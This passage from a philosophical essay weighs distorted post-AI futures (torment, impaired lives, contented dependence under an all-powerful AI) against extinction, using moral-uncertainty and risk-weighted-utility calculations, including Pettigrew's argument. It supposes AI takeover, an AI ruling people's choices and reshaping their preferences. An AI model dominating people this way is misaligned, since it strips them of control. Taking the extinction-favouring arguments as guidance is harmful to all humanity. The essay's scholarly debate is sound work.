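Domination also comes in degrees. Luck points out that, according to Pettit, freedom from it varies in both intensity and extent. An AI that could only stop people from building weapons that would kill everyone would leave them nearly all their choices, while another might choose everyone's job, partner and meals. If complete control reduced the value of each life by 60 units, and the reduction were proportional to the share of choices the AI controlled, contented dependence would be equal in value to extinction when the AI controlled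 two-thirds of choices.

This helps less if we measure domination by what the AI could do, because a superintelligence could probably interfere with almost any choice. An AI that never interfered would then count as dominating people nearly as much as one that ran their lives. Measuring by what the AI actually does would avoid this, but it would also imply that a slave whose master leaves her alone is nearly free, which republicans deny. A mixed measure seems more sensible. It could count unchecked power as a harm and the use of that power as a considerably greater one.

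Control over one's own life is also different from control over humanity's future. The contented dependents have lost both, but one person among eight billion has almost no say in humanity's future anyway. If she could still choose her work and friends, losing that tiny say might be a small loss for her, even if humanity as a whole had lost something important. More of the loss would then be of something that matters apart from people's welfare.

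### Having nothing left to do

People might also lose their sense of purpose. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) calls this an *ikigai risk*, after a Japanese word for one's purpose in life. In this scenario, everyone is safe and comfortable but aimless, because AI has become better than people at art, research and every other activity that used to give their lives meaning. The paper separates ikigai risks from the risks of extinction and extended suffering.

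Loss of purpose is also separate from domination. An AI that obeyed every human instruction could still leave nobody with anything useful to do, and a tyrant's subjects can find a strong sense of purpose in trying to overthrow him. Since successful alignment may also bring a loss of purpose, that loss isn't a reason to single out near misses.

If people feel the loss of purpose as boredom or despair, it is suffering and belongs in s. Contented dependence has only 5 units of suffering, so either people don't feel the loss much or the case is less realistic than it looks. If they don't feel it at all, purpose is another good that their lives lack, and its absence can't by itself make those lives bad. Including the loss in both s and a would again count it twice.

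People might find new purposes. Grey and Segerie mention artificial limits that would keep human effort relevant, though they wonder whether meaning preserved this way would satisfy anyone. Chess players still compete although computers have beaten the best of them for decades, which suggests that being outclassed needn't make an activity pointless. De Brigard points to Second Life, a virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But chess players and Second Life users can also do other things, so their experience is only modest evidence about a world where games are the only purposes left.

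### Life under an all-powerful ruler

In 2026, readers of a paper by Nick Bostrom on the timing of superintelligence argued about a version of this future with a human in charge. One reader objected that the paper compared ordinary lives, much longer lives and death for everyone, but left out futures worse than death, such as inescapable servitude. They thought many near misses would end that way, especially if powerful people aligned an AI with themselves and used it to rule everyone else forever.

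Another reader replied that there would be no economic reason for servitude once machines did everything better. This reader imagined a selfish but not sadistic ruler whose subjects live forever in luxury and have been brainwashed into gratitude. The reader conceded that this wouldn't be ideal, but thought it might still be far better than today's world of death and suffering. The first reader answered that powerful people want to feel dominant, and that they might stage wars, breed people selectively, trade in human beings, and alter minds until people behaved like the house-elves in *Harry Potter*, who live to serve.

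Much of this dispute is about what would happen. Staged wars would involve a lot of suffering, and both readers might well rank a future full of them below extinction even if neither valued control. The pessimist has some historical support, since absolute rulers have often been cruel, but none of them had machines that made other people's labour worthless.

The grateful subjects and the house-elves are the test cases for a. Both groups are content because someone has altered their minds, and their ruler is plainly an agent with power over them, so Pettit's conditions clearly apply. The optimist's verdict implies that a is fairly small, or at least smaller than the value of an endless comfortable life. If the harm of domination builds up year by year along with the comfort, a longer life won't change which is larger. If it is instead a fixed harm for each person, as the formula assumes, a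 long enough life will outweigh it. A harm of forty units is large compared with the value of one ordinary lifetime but small compared with that of ten thousand happy years.

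## How should the two be ranked when the ethics and the outcome are uncertain?

The first row of this table is the total view, and each other row changes one of its premises. The values are per life, with X, the badness of extinction in itself, at zero:

| View | Torment | Impaired lives | Contented dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | −100 | +10 | +40 |
| Suffering weight of 3 | −300 | −90 | +30 |
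| Critical level of 20 | −120 | −10 | +20 |
| Only suffering counts | −100 | −50 | −5 |
| Domination as a harm of 50 | −150 | −40 | −10 |

Torment ranks below extinction on every view in the table. Impaired lives rank above extinction only on the total view. Contented dependence ranks below extinction only if suffering alone counts or domination is a large harm. But the number of views that support a ranking is not evidence for it, since the table could just as well have listed ten different critical levels as separate rows.

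Someone who finds all four alternatives too extreme could still rank impaired lives below extinction by combining three smaller changes. On its own, a suffering weight of 1.1 leaves each impaired life at +5. A critical level of 3 leaves it at +7, as does a harm of 3 for living under the AI's power. Together, they give 60 − 1.1 × 50 − 3 − 3 = −1. Contented dependence is still worth +33.5 on the same premises.

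A small X can reverse this ranking just as easily. A deficit of 1 per life totals 10 billion units, so any X above that puts impaired lives back above extinction. That total equals the value of only 100 million splendid lives at +100 each. Nobody can estimate these premises precisely enough to be confident about a case this close.

### Following the likeliest view

The simplest way to deal with moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which ethical theory is correct) is to follow the theory that seems most likely. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call this "My Favorite Theory" and reject it, partly because the answer depends on how finely one divides the theories. Suppose someone has 40% confidence in the total view and 60% in a critical-level view, so she ranks impaired lives below extinction. If she then divides that 60% equally between critical levels of 20 and 25,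 the total view becomes the most likely theory, and she has to rank impaired lives above extinction even though she is still 60% confident that they belong below it.

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defend the approach, would count two theories as one only if a person is certain never to face a situation where the theories conflict. That removes the arbitrariness, but a person may then have very little confidence in her favourite theory. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, someone is 98% confident that benefits to the worse off count for more, but she spreads that confidence evenly over 98 slightly different formulas. Each formula gets 1%, so her favourite theory is utilitarianism, at 2%.

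She could instead add up her confidence in all the theories that support each verdict. The result then doesn't depend on how she divides the theories, but she still ignores how much is at stake under each one. Someone with 51% confidence in the total view and 49% in a suffering weight of 3 would rank impaired lives above extinction, even though they are better than extinction by 10 on the first view and worse by 90 on the second.

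MacAskill and colleagues use a medical case to show why the stakes matter. Susan is deciding how to use a medicine, and she thinks a chimpanzee's welfare is as likely to have moral value as not. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other. A third is slightly wrong on both, but it seems the sensible choice even though she is certain it is wrong.

### Averaging across views

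MacAskill and colleagues recommend treating uncertainty about ethics like uncertainty about facts. For each outcome, one multiplies the value that each theory gives it by one's confidence in that theory, and adds up the results:

expected value = Σ pᵢ × Vᵢ

It can make sense to assign probabilities to ethical theories even though a true one is presumably true necessarily. The thousandth digit of π could not have been different either, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still be willing to pay up to ten cents for a bet that pays a dollar if the digit is 7.

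People also can't always tell which kind of uncertainty they have. Someone who doubts that impaired lives are worth living may not know whether she is unsure how such lives would feel or unsure where the neutral level lies. It would be strange if she had to find out which before she could rank distorted survival against extinction.

Suppose she has 60% confidence in the total view and 10% in each of the other four views in the table. Her confidence-weighted averages are then −127 for torment, −13 for impaired lives and +27.5 for contented dependence. So she should rank impaired lives below extinction, even though she thinks the total view is probably right and it ranks them above extinction. Impaired lives would break even with extinction if she were about 83% confident in the total view and divided the rest equally among the other four.

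The average is lower than the total view's figure because all four alternatives lower it. Mogensen describes a similar asymmetry for critical levels. Philosophers defend levels of zero and above, but he knows of no plausible theory that has a negative critical level and ignores how well off unaffected people are. He shows that having confidence p in the total view and 1 − p in a critical level of c is equivalent, for most purposes, to accepting a critical level of (1 − p)c. Having 25% confidence in a critical level of 50, with the rest in the total view, is therefore like accepting a critical level of 12.5, which is enough to rank impaired lives below extinction.

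Some views favor survival instead, including the view that extinction is bad in itself, by an amount X. In the 60% case, impaired lives fall short by a total of 130 billion units, which a 10% chance that X is 1,300 billion would offset. But an X that large would also make torment rank above extinction on the total view.

The average view also favours survival if the creatures who lived before us had bad enough lives. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord argue that this view loses its influence when the background population is large. Against 2.3 × 10^13 past lives averaging zero, adding ten billion people at +10 raises the average by about 0.004. On a view with a critical level of 20, the same addition is a loss of 100 billion. The rise in the average shrinks as the background grows, while the critical-level loss stays the same. Their result assumes that the way we compare units between the two views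 doesn't depend on the size of the background.

### Comparing units between theories

These averages all assume that one unit means the same thing on every view, but rescaling a view changes its units without changing its rankings. For example, a suffering weight of 3 can mean that suffering counts three times as much as on the total view, which gives impaired lives 60 − 150 = −90, or that happiness counts a third as much, which gives 60/3 − 50 = −30. Both versions rank every future in the same order, but someone who is 80% confident in the total view gets an average of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10 with the first and 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 with the second.

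MacAskill and colleagues think a scale of value exists independently of any particular theory. On their account, the two versions are different theories, and we can ask how plausible each one is. A person's reason for changing her mind may help her decide between them. In their example, someone who used to care more about her own family comes to think that everyone matters equally. If she changed her mind because favouring her relatives seemed arbitrary, she should probably now value strangers as highly as she used to value her family.

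Someone who stopped weighting happiness and suffering equally because she realized how terrible suffering can be has reason to keep her old value for happiness and raise the weight of suffering. Someone who stopped because she became less impressed by pleasure has reason to keep her old value for suffering and lower the weight of happiness. This is decent advice for people who remember changing their minds, but it doesn't apply to the many people who have always been unsure.

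For theories that share no scale, one proposal is to adjust the units so that every theory's values have the same variance across the available options. This gives roughly equal weight to theories in which one is equally confident. With only two options, the difference between them is then equally large under every theory, so the rule picks the option that one is more than 50% confident is better. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, objects that this makes the rule insensitive to stakes, which was the fault of the simpler rules it was meant to replace.

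The adjustment can also make the ranking of two options depend on whether an irrelevant third option is available. Suppose someone has 60% confidence in the total view and 40% in a suffering weight of 3. If impaired lives and extinction are the only options, impaired lives rank higher, by 60 to 40. If torment is added as a third option, impaired lives score 0.20 standard deviations above extinction on the total view and 0.72 below it on the other. The weighted sum is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.72, or about −0.17, so impaired lives now rank below extinction.

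### When the largest numbers win

Without the adjustment, a theory with large enough numbers can decide the ranking almost alone, even if the person ranking the outcomes considers it almost certainly false. Suppose she gives a one-in-a-thousand chance to a suffering weight of 100,000. On that view, each life in contented dependence is worth about −500,000, which lowers the average by 500 and outweighs the +40 from the total view. If she also gives a one-in-a-million chance to a view on which X is 10^20, that adds 10^14 units in favour of survival, about twenty times the first view's reduction, so contented dependence again ranks above extinction.

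This is the problem of *fanaticism*. Baker compares such theories to the mugger in a well-known thought experiment, who promises an astronomical reward to anyone who hands over their wallet. However unlikely he is to keep his word, he can always promise a reward large enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

Ranking the two is harder when a theory gives something infinite weight. If one theory treats torment as infinitely bad and another treats the end of humanity as infinitely bad, any confidence in both can leave the expected value of survival undefined. MacAskill and colleagues admit that their rule fails with such infinite values. They reply that uncertainty about facts causes the same problem, since nobody can rule out that some action leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect that a solution for factual uncertainty will probably work for moral uncertainty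 too.

Baker doubts that the solutions carry over. One solution puts a ceiling on how good or bad anything can be for a rational person. But on the total view, the world keeps getting better as happy lives are added, so adding a ceiling turns it into a different theory. The problem therefore remains for anyone who has some confidence in the original total view.

MacAskill and colleagues also point out that a theory on which torment is infinitely worse than any ordinary loss can be put on a common scale with the total view in two ways. The two theories might agree about how bad ordinary losses are, in which case the first theory's verdict on torment dominates everything. Or they might agree about how bad torment is, in which case the first theory treats ordinary losses as infinitely less important than the total view does, and its verdict on torment doesn't dominate. Someone who gives both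 possibilities some credence can reach a fairly normal compromise.

Most people would leave out theories they find far-fetched. That may be the best available policy for ranking the three futures, but it is hard to decide which theories to exclude without choosing the ranking in advance.

### A gamble between comfort and torment

People facing a near miss would probably also not know which future it would lead to. Suppose survival will turn out to be either contented dependence or torment, and the chance of torment is q. On the total view, the expected value per life is

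40 × (1 − q) − 100 × q

which is zero when q is 40/140, or 28.6%. Survival ranks above extinction only if torment is less likely than that. Someone who divides her confidence equally between the total view and a critical level of 20 would put contented dependence at +30 and torment at −110, so for her the limit is 30/140, or 21.4%.

Many people would find a 28% chance of torment for ten billion people far too high, even if they agreed that the numbers were right. Expected value can't explain this reaction, because it weights each outcome by its probability and nothing else. Lara Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility theory* allows people to give extra weight to the worse outcomes. With two outcomes, the value of a gamble is

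worst + r(p) × (best − worst)

where p is the probability of the better outcome. The function r rises continuously from 0 to 1 and represents a person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected value. A cautious person's r is lower than p, for example p². With more than two outcomes, we start from the worst and add each step up in value, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that far.

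Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, illustrates the theory with a birdwatcher called Sheila, who enjoys every new species equally. At one nature reserve she is certain to see 49 new species, and at another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second reserve has a higher expected number, 50, but choosing the first seems rational. If r(p) = p², the second is worth only 0.25 × 100 = 25 to her.

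One commenter on his forum post *longtermism risk and extinction* points out that we can explain Sheila's choice without this theory. Seeing no birds might make her feel bad, in which case that outcome would be worth less than zero and ordinary expected value would also favour the first reserve. This explanation doesn't work for the gamble between comfort and torment, because the values +40 and −100 already include everything people feel.

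With r(p) = p², survival breaks even when −100 + (1 − q)² × 140 = 0, which makes q about 15.5%. The limits on the chance of torment, under three of the views in the table, are:

| View | Expected value | Squared probability |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 28.6% | 15.5% |
| Critical level of 20 | 14.3% | 7.4% |
| Suffering weight of 3 | 9.1% | 4.7% |

On the other two views, no chance of torment is low enough, because contented dependence already ranks below extinction.

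Buchak thinks a person can reasonably care about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. If r is a power of p, the exponent is then about 2.6, which lowers the total view's limit to 12.2%. So someone about as cautious as Buchak considers reasonable could still rank survival above extinction at a 10% chance of torment, if she accepted the total view's figures.

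### Pettigrew's argument

Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to human survival in general. His target is longtermism, the view that the most urgent global priorities are to ensure a long future and make it go well. He considers four possible futures, with value measured in years of extraordinarily happy life:

| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
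| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

He then imagines giving money to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000. The Quiet End Foundation works towards a peaceful and painless end of humanity, and raises the chance of extinction by the same amount. The other probabilities shift in proportion. By expected value, giving to the Happy Future Fund is about a billion units better than doing nothing, and giving to the Quiet End Foundation is about a billion units worse.

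When r(p) = p^k and k is greater than 1.5, Pettigrew finds that the order reverses and the Quiet End Foundation comes out best. If k is 2, for example, squaring the chance of the long happy future reduces it from 10^−5 to 10^−10, so that future contributes only 10^9. The weight on the long miserable future roughly doubles, from 10^−7 to 2 × 10^−7, so it contributes −2 × 10^12. The middling futures add only about 10^11. A person doesn't have to be very cautious for the order to reverse. Someone with a k of 1.5 values an even chance of 100 birds about as much as 35 birds for certain, and Mogensen finds that any k above about 1.38 favours extinction in this model.

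The conclusion doesn't depend on the initial probability of extinction, but it can depend on how much value art and science add to the long happy future. If their absence takes nothing away from the miserable future, the result reverses when they multiply the happy future's value by more than about 2.5 at k = 1.5, or by more than 8 at k = 1.6. The argument also depends on how people feel about the difference between chances of one in 100,000 and one in ten million, and few people have a settled attitude to chances that small. The gamble between comfort and torment is easier to judge because its probabilities are more familiar.

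Pettigrew also argues that even people who like risk should choose cautiously here. He imagines the leader of a group of roped climbers who has to decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of the eight climbers would take the risk, but he thinks she should turn back. He infers that anyone choosing for others, where serious harm is possible, should give extra weight to the more cautious of those others. Since most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, everyone may have to choose as a cautious person would.

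Pettigrew doesn't say that anyone should act on this argument. In the 2022 draft he says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and in the abstract of the published version he presents the argument as a challenge to longtermism, not as a case for hastening extinction.

### Replies to Pettigrew

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) questions whether other people's caution should count in this way. A duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent can explain the climbers case more simply. It also explains why a doctor who doesn't know how a patient feels about risk in general may still perform a risky but beneficial operation if the patient has agreed to it.

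Future people make the ranking harder still, because our choices affect who they will be and how they will feel about risk. In one example, a parent can have a cautious child now, whose life will turn out either very happy or very unhappy, or wait and have a different child, who will love risk but is certain to have a merely satisfied life. The cautious child would prefer that the parent had waited, and the risk-loving child would prefer that the parent had not, so either choice is wrong by the standards of the child who exists. An AI that shaped people's preferences would make this problem worse, since it could produce people who accepted any risk it had already decided to take.

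Mogensen adds that a gamble has no risk-weighted value for a person who exists in only some of its outcomes, because she has no level of welfare in the others. Nearly everyone in a long future would exist in only some outcomes. Anyone can still be cautious about total welfare, but respect for future people's own attitudes to risk doesn't seem to require it.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also object to extinction as the remedy. If a long miserable future is the worst outcome, it would be better to work against it directly, for instance by preventing permanent totalitarianism. If two actions reduce its probability equally, the one that makes good or middling futures more likely is better, at any level of caution, than the one that makes extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could hasten extinction peacefully, and violent attempts might fail and leave a worse world, raising the risk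 of misery. This is a strong argument about what to do, but it doesn't change the ranking of outcomes, because someone can think that preventing torment is far better than extinction and still rank a gamble on torment below extinction.

Another reply is that extinction is risky too. Mogensen points out that Pettigrew's model treats the world after extinction as certain, when animals or AI successors might remain, and that human values are at least easier to predict than an AI's. Comparing distorted survival with a painless extinction that leaves no minds behind excludes this risk by definition, but people choosing between real outcomes can't exclude it.

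Even if the Earth were certain to be empty, uncertainty about the rest of the universe could matter. What happens elsewhere doesn't affect how options rank by expected value, but it can affect how they rank by risk-weighted value. Mogensen compares a certain gain of 2 units with an even chance of 1 or 4. With the risk weighting r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1.75, so a cautious person takes the 2. Suppose the rest of the universe contains 0, 5 or 10 units, with probabilities of 20%, 60% and 20%. The risk-weighted value of the whole universe is then 5.4 with the certain gain and 5.57 with the gamble, so she prefers the gamble. The total is already uncertain, so a small extra risk makes little difference to her prospects.

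He adds a similar background to Pettigrew's model, with a 60% chance of zero welfare elsewhere and a 20% chance each of −10^25 and +10^25. Survival then ranks above extinction even when k is 21. With the same background and r(p) = p², the highest acceptable chance of torment in the earlier gamble rises from 15.5% to about 21.2%. A cautious person would therefore have to consider the welfare of aliens when ranking the two. This is odd, but it follows from the risk-weighted theory, and someone who relies on that theory to favour extinction can hardly object to it.

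People may also be unsure whether Buchak's theory is correct. Mogensen argues that this uncertainty favours maximizing expected value, at least if her theory merely permits caution. Both theories then permit maximizing expected value, and only hers permits anything else, so maximizing it avoids the risk of acting wrongly. This argument doesn't apply if, as Buchak and Pettigrew believe, we have a moral duty to future people to be cautious.

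### A chance of later recovery

A distorted future might improve later, and extinction can't. Suppose that the first tenth of the lives after a near miss are worth −15 each. If humanity recovers at that point, the remaining lives are worth +40, and otherwise they stay at −15. With recovery, the average is 0.1 × −15 + 0.9 × 40 = +34.5. If the chance of recovery is p, survival breaks even with extinction when

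34.5 × p − 15 × (1 − p) = 0

so p has to be about 30%. With r(p) = p², it has to be about 55%.

The chance of recovery needed to rank survival above extinction depends heavily on when recovery would come. If it came only after half the lives had passed, the chance would have to be about 55%, even by expected value. If it came after more than 73% of them, even certain recovery would not be enough. The required chance also depends on how bad the early lives are. If they were in torment at −100, and later lives would be just as bad without recovery, survival would need a 79% chance of recovery after the first tenth of lives.

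These figures assume the same number of people either way. If recovery allowed a thousand billion people to live at +40 after the first billion, while failure left the population at ten billion, about a 0.4% chance of recovery would be enough. But an AI that doesn't recover might also create enormous populations, and then the required chance could rise again.

A chance of recovery is also worth more if a bad future can be ended early. If the unrecovered future ended painlessly after the first tenth of its lives, failure would mean a loss of only 1.5 units per life, averaged over all ten billion, and survival would be as good as extinction at a 4.2% chance of recovery. But someone would have to know that recovery had failed and be able to end that future, and people who had lost control to an AI might be able to do neither. The loss of control would then make survival a much worse gamble,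 even if domination were not an evil in itself.

Delay would normally have another advantage, as Kowalczyk and Venkatesh note, since it gives people time to learn how good the future is likely to be and to develop new abilities. But in their example, a risk-weighted theory ranks waiting below immediate extinction. Two planets have a 70% chance of both becoming utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance of both becoming dystopias, worth −100 each. With r(p) = p², this gamble isn't worth taking on either planet. If humanity on the first planet goes extinct at once, the gamble on the second remains, which scores −2. If humanity waits before going extinct, it has a 50% chance of acquiring the technology to prevent civilization on the second planet as well, but waiting scores −15.5. This is because the added middle outcome, with both planets empty, takes more weight from the best outcome than from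 the worst. Risk aversion is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a chance of recovery is worth.

The likelihood of recovery is an empirical question, and there is little direct evidence on it. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect an AI takeover to be irreversible, because AI capabilities would grow so much faster than human ones. If they are right, humans are unlikely to regain control after a near miss that has led to a takeover.

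Lives could still improve if the AI discovered its mistake. An AI that wanted people to be happy but had a slightly wrong idea of a happy mind might correct that idea as it learned more, if its goal was happiness itself and not the mistaken model. Lives could also get worse. Suppose that after the first tenth of lives at −15, there is also a 10% chance that the remaining people end up in torment at −100. Survival would then need about a 46% chance of recovery to break even, instead of 30%.
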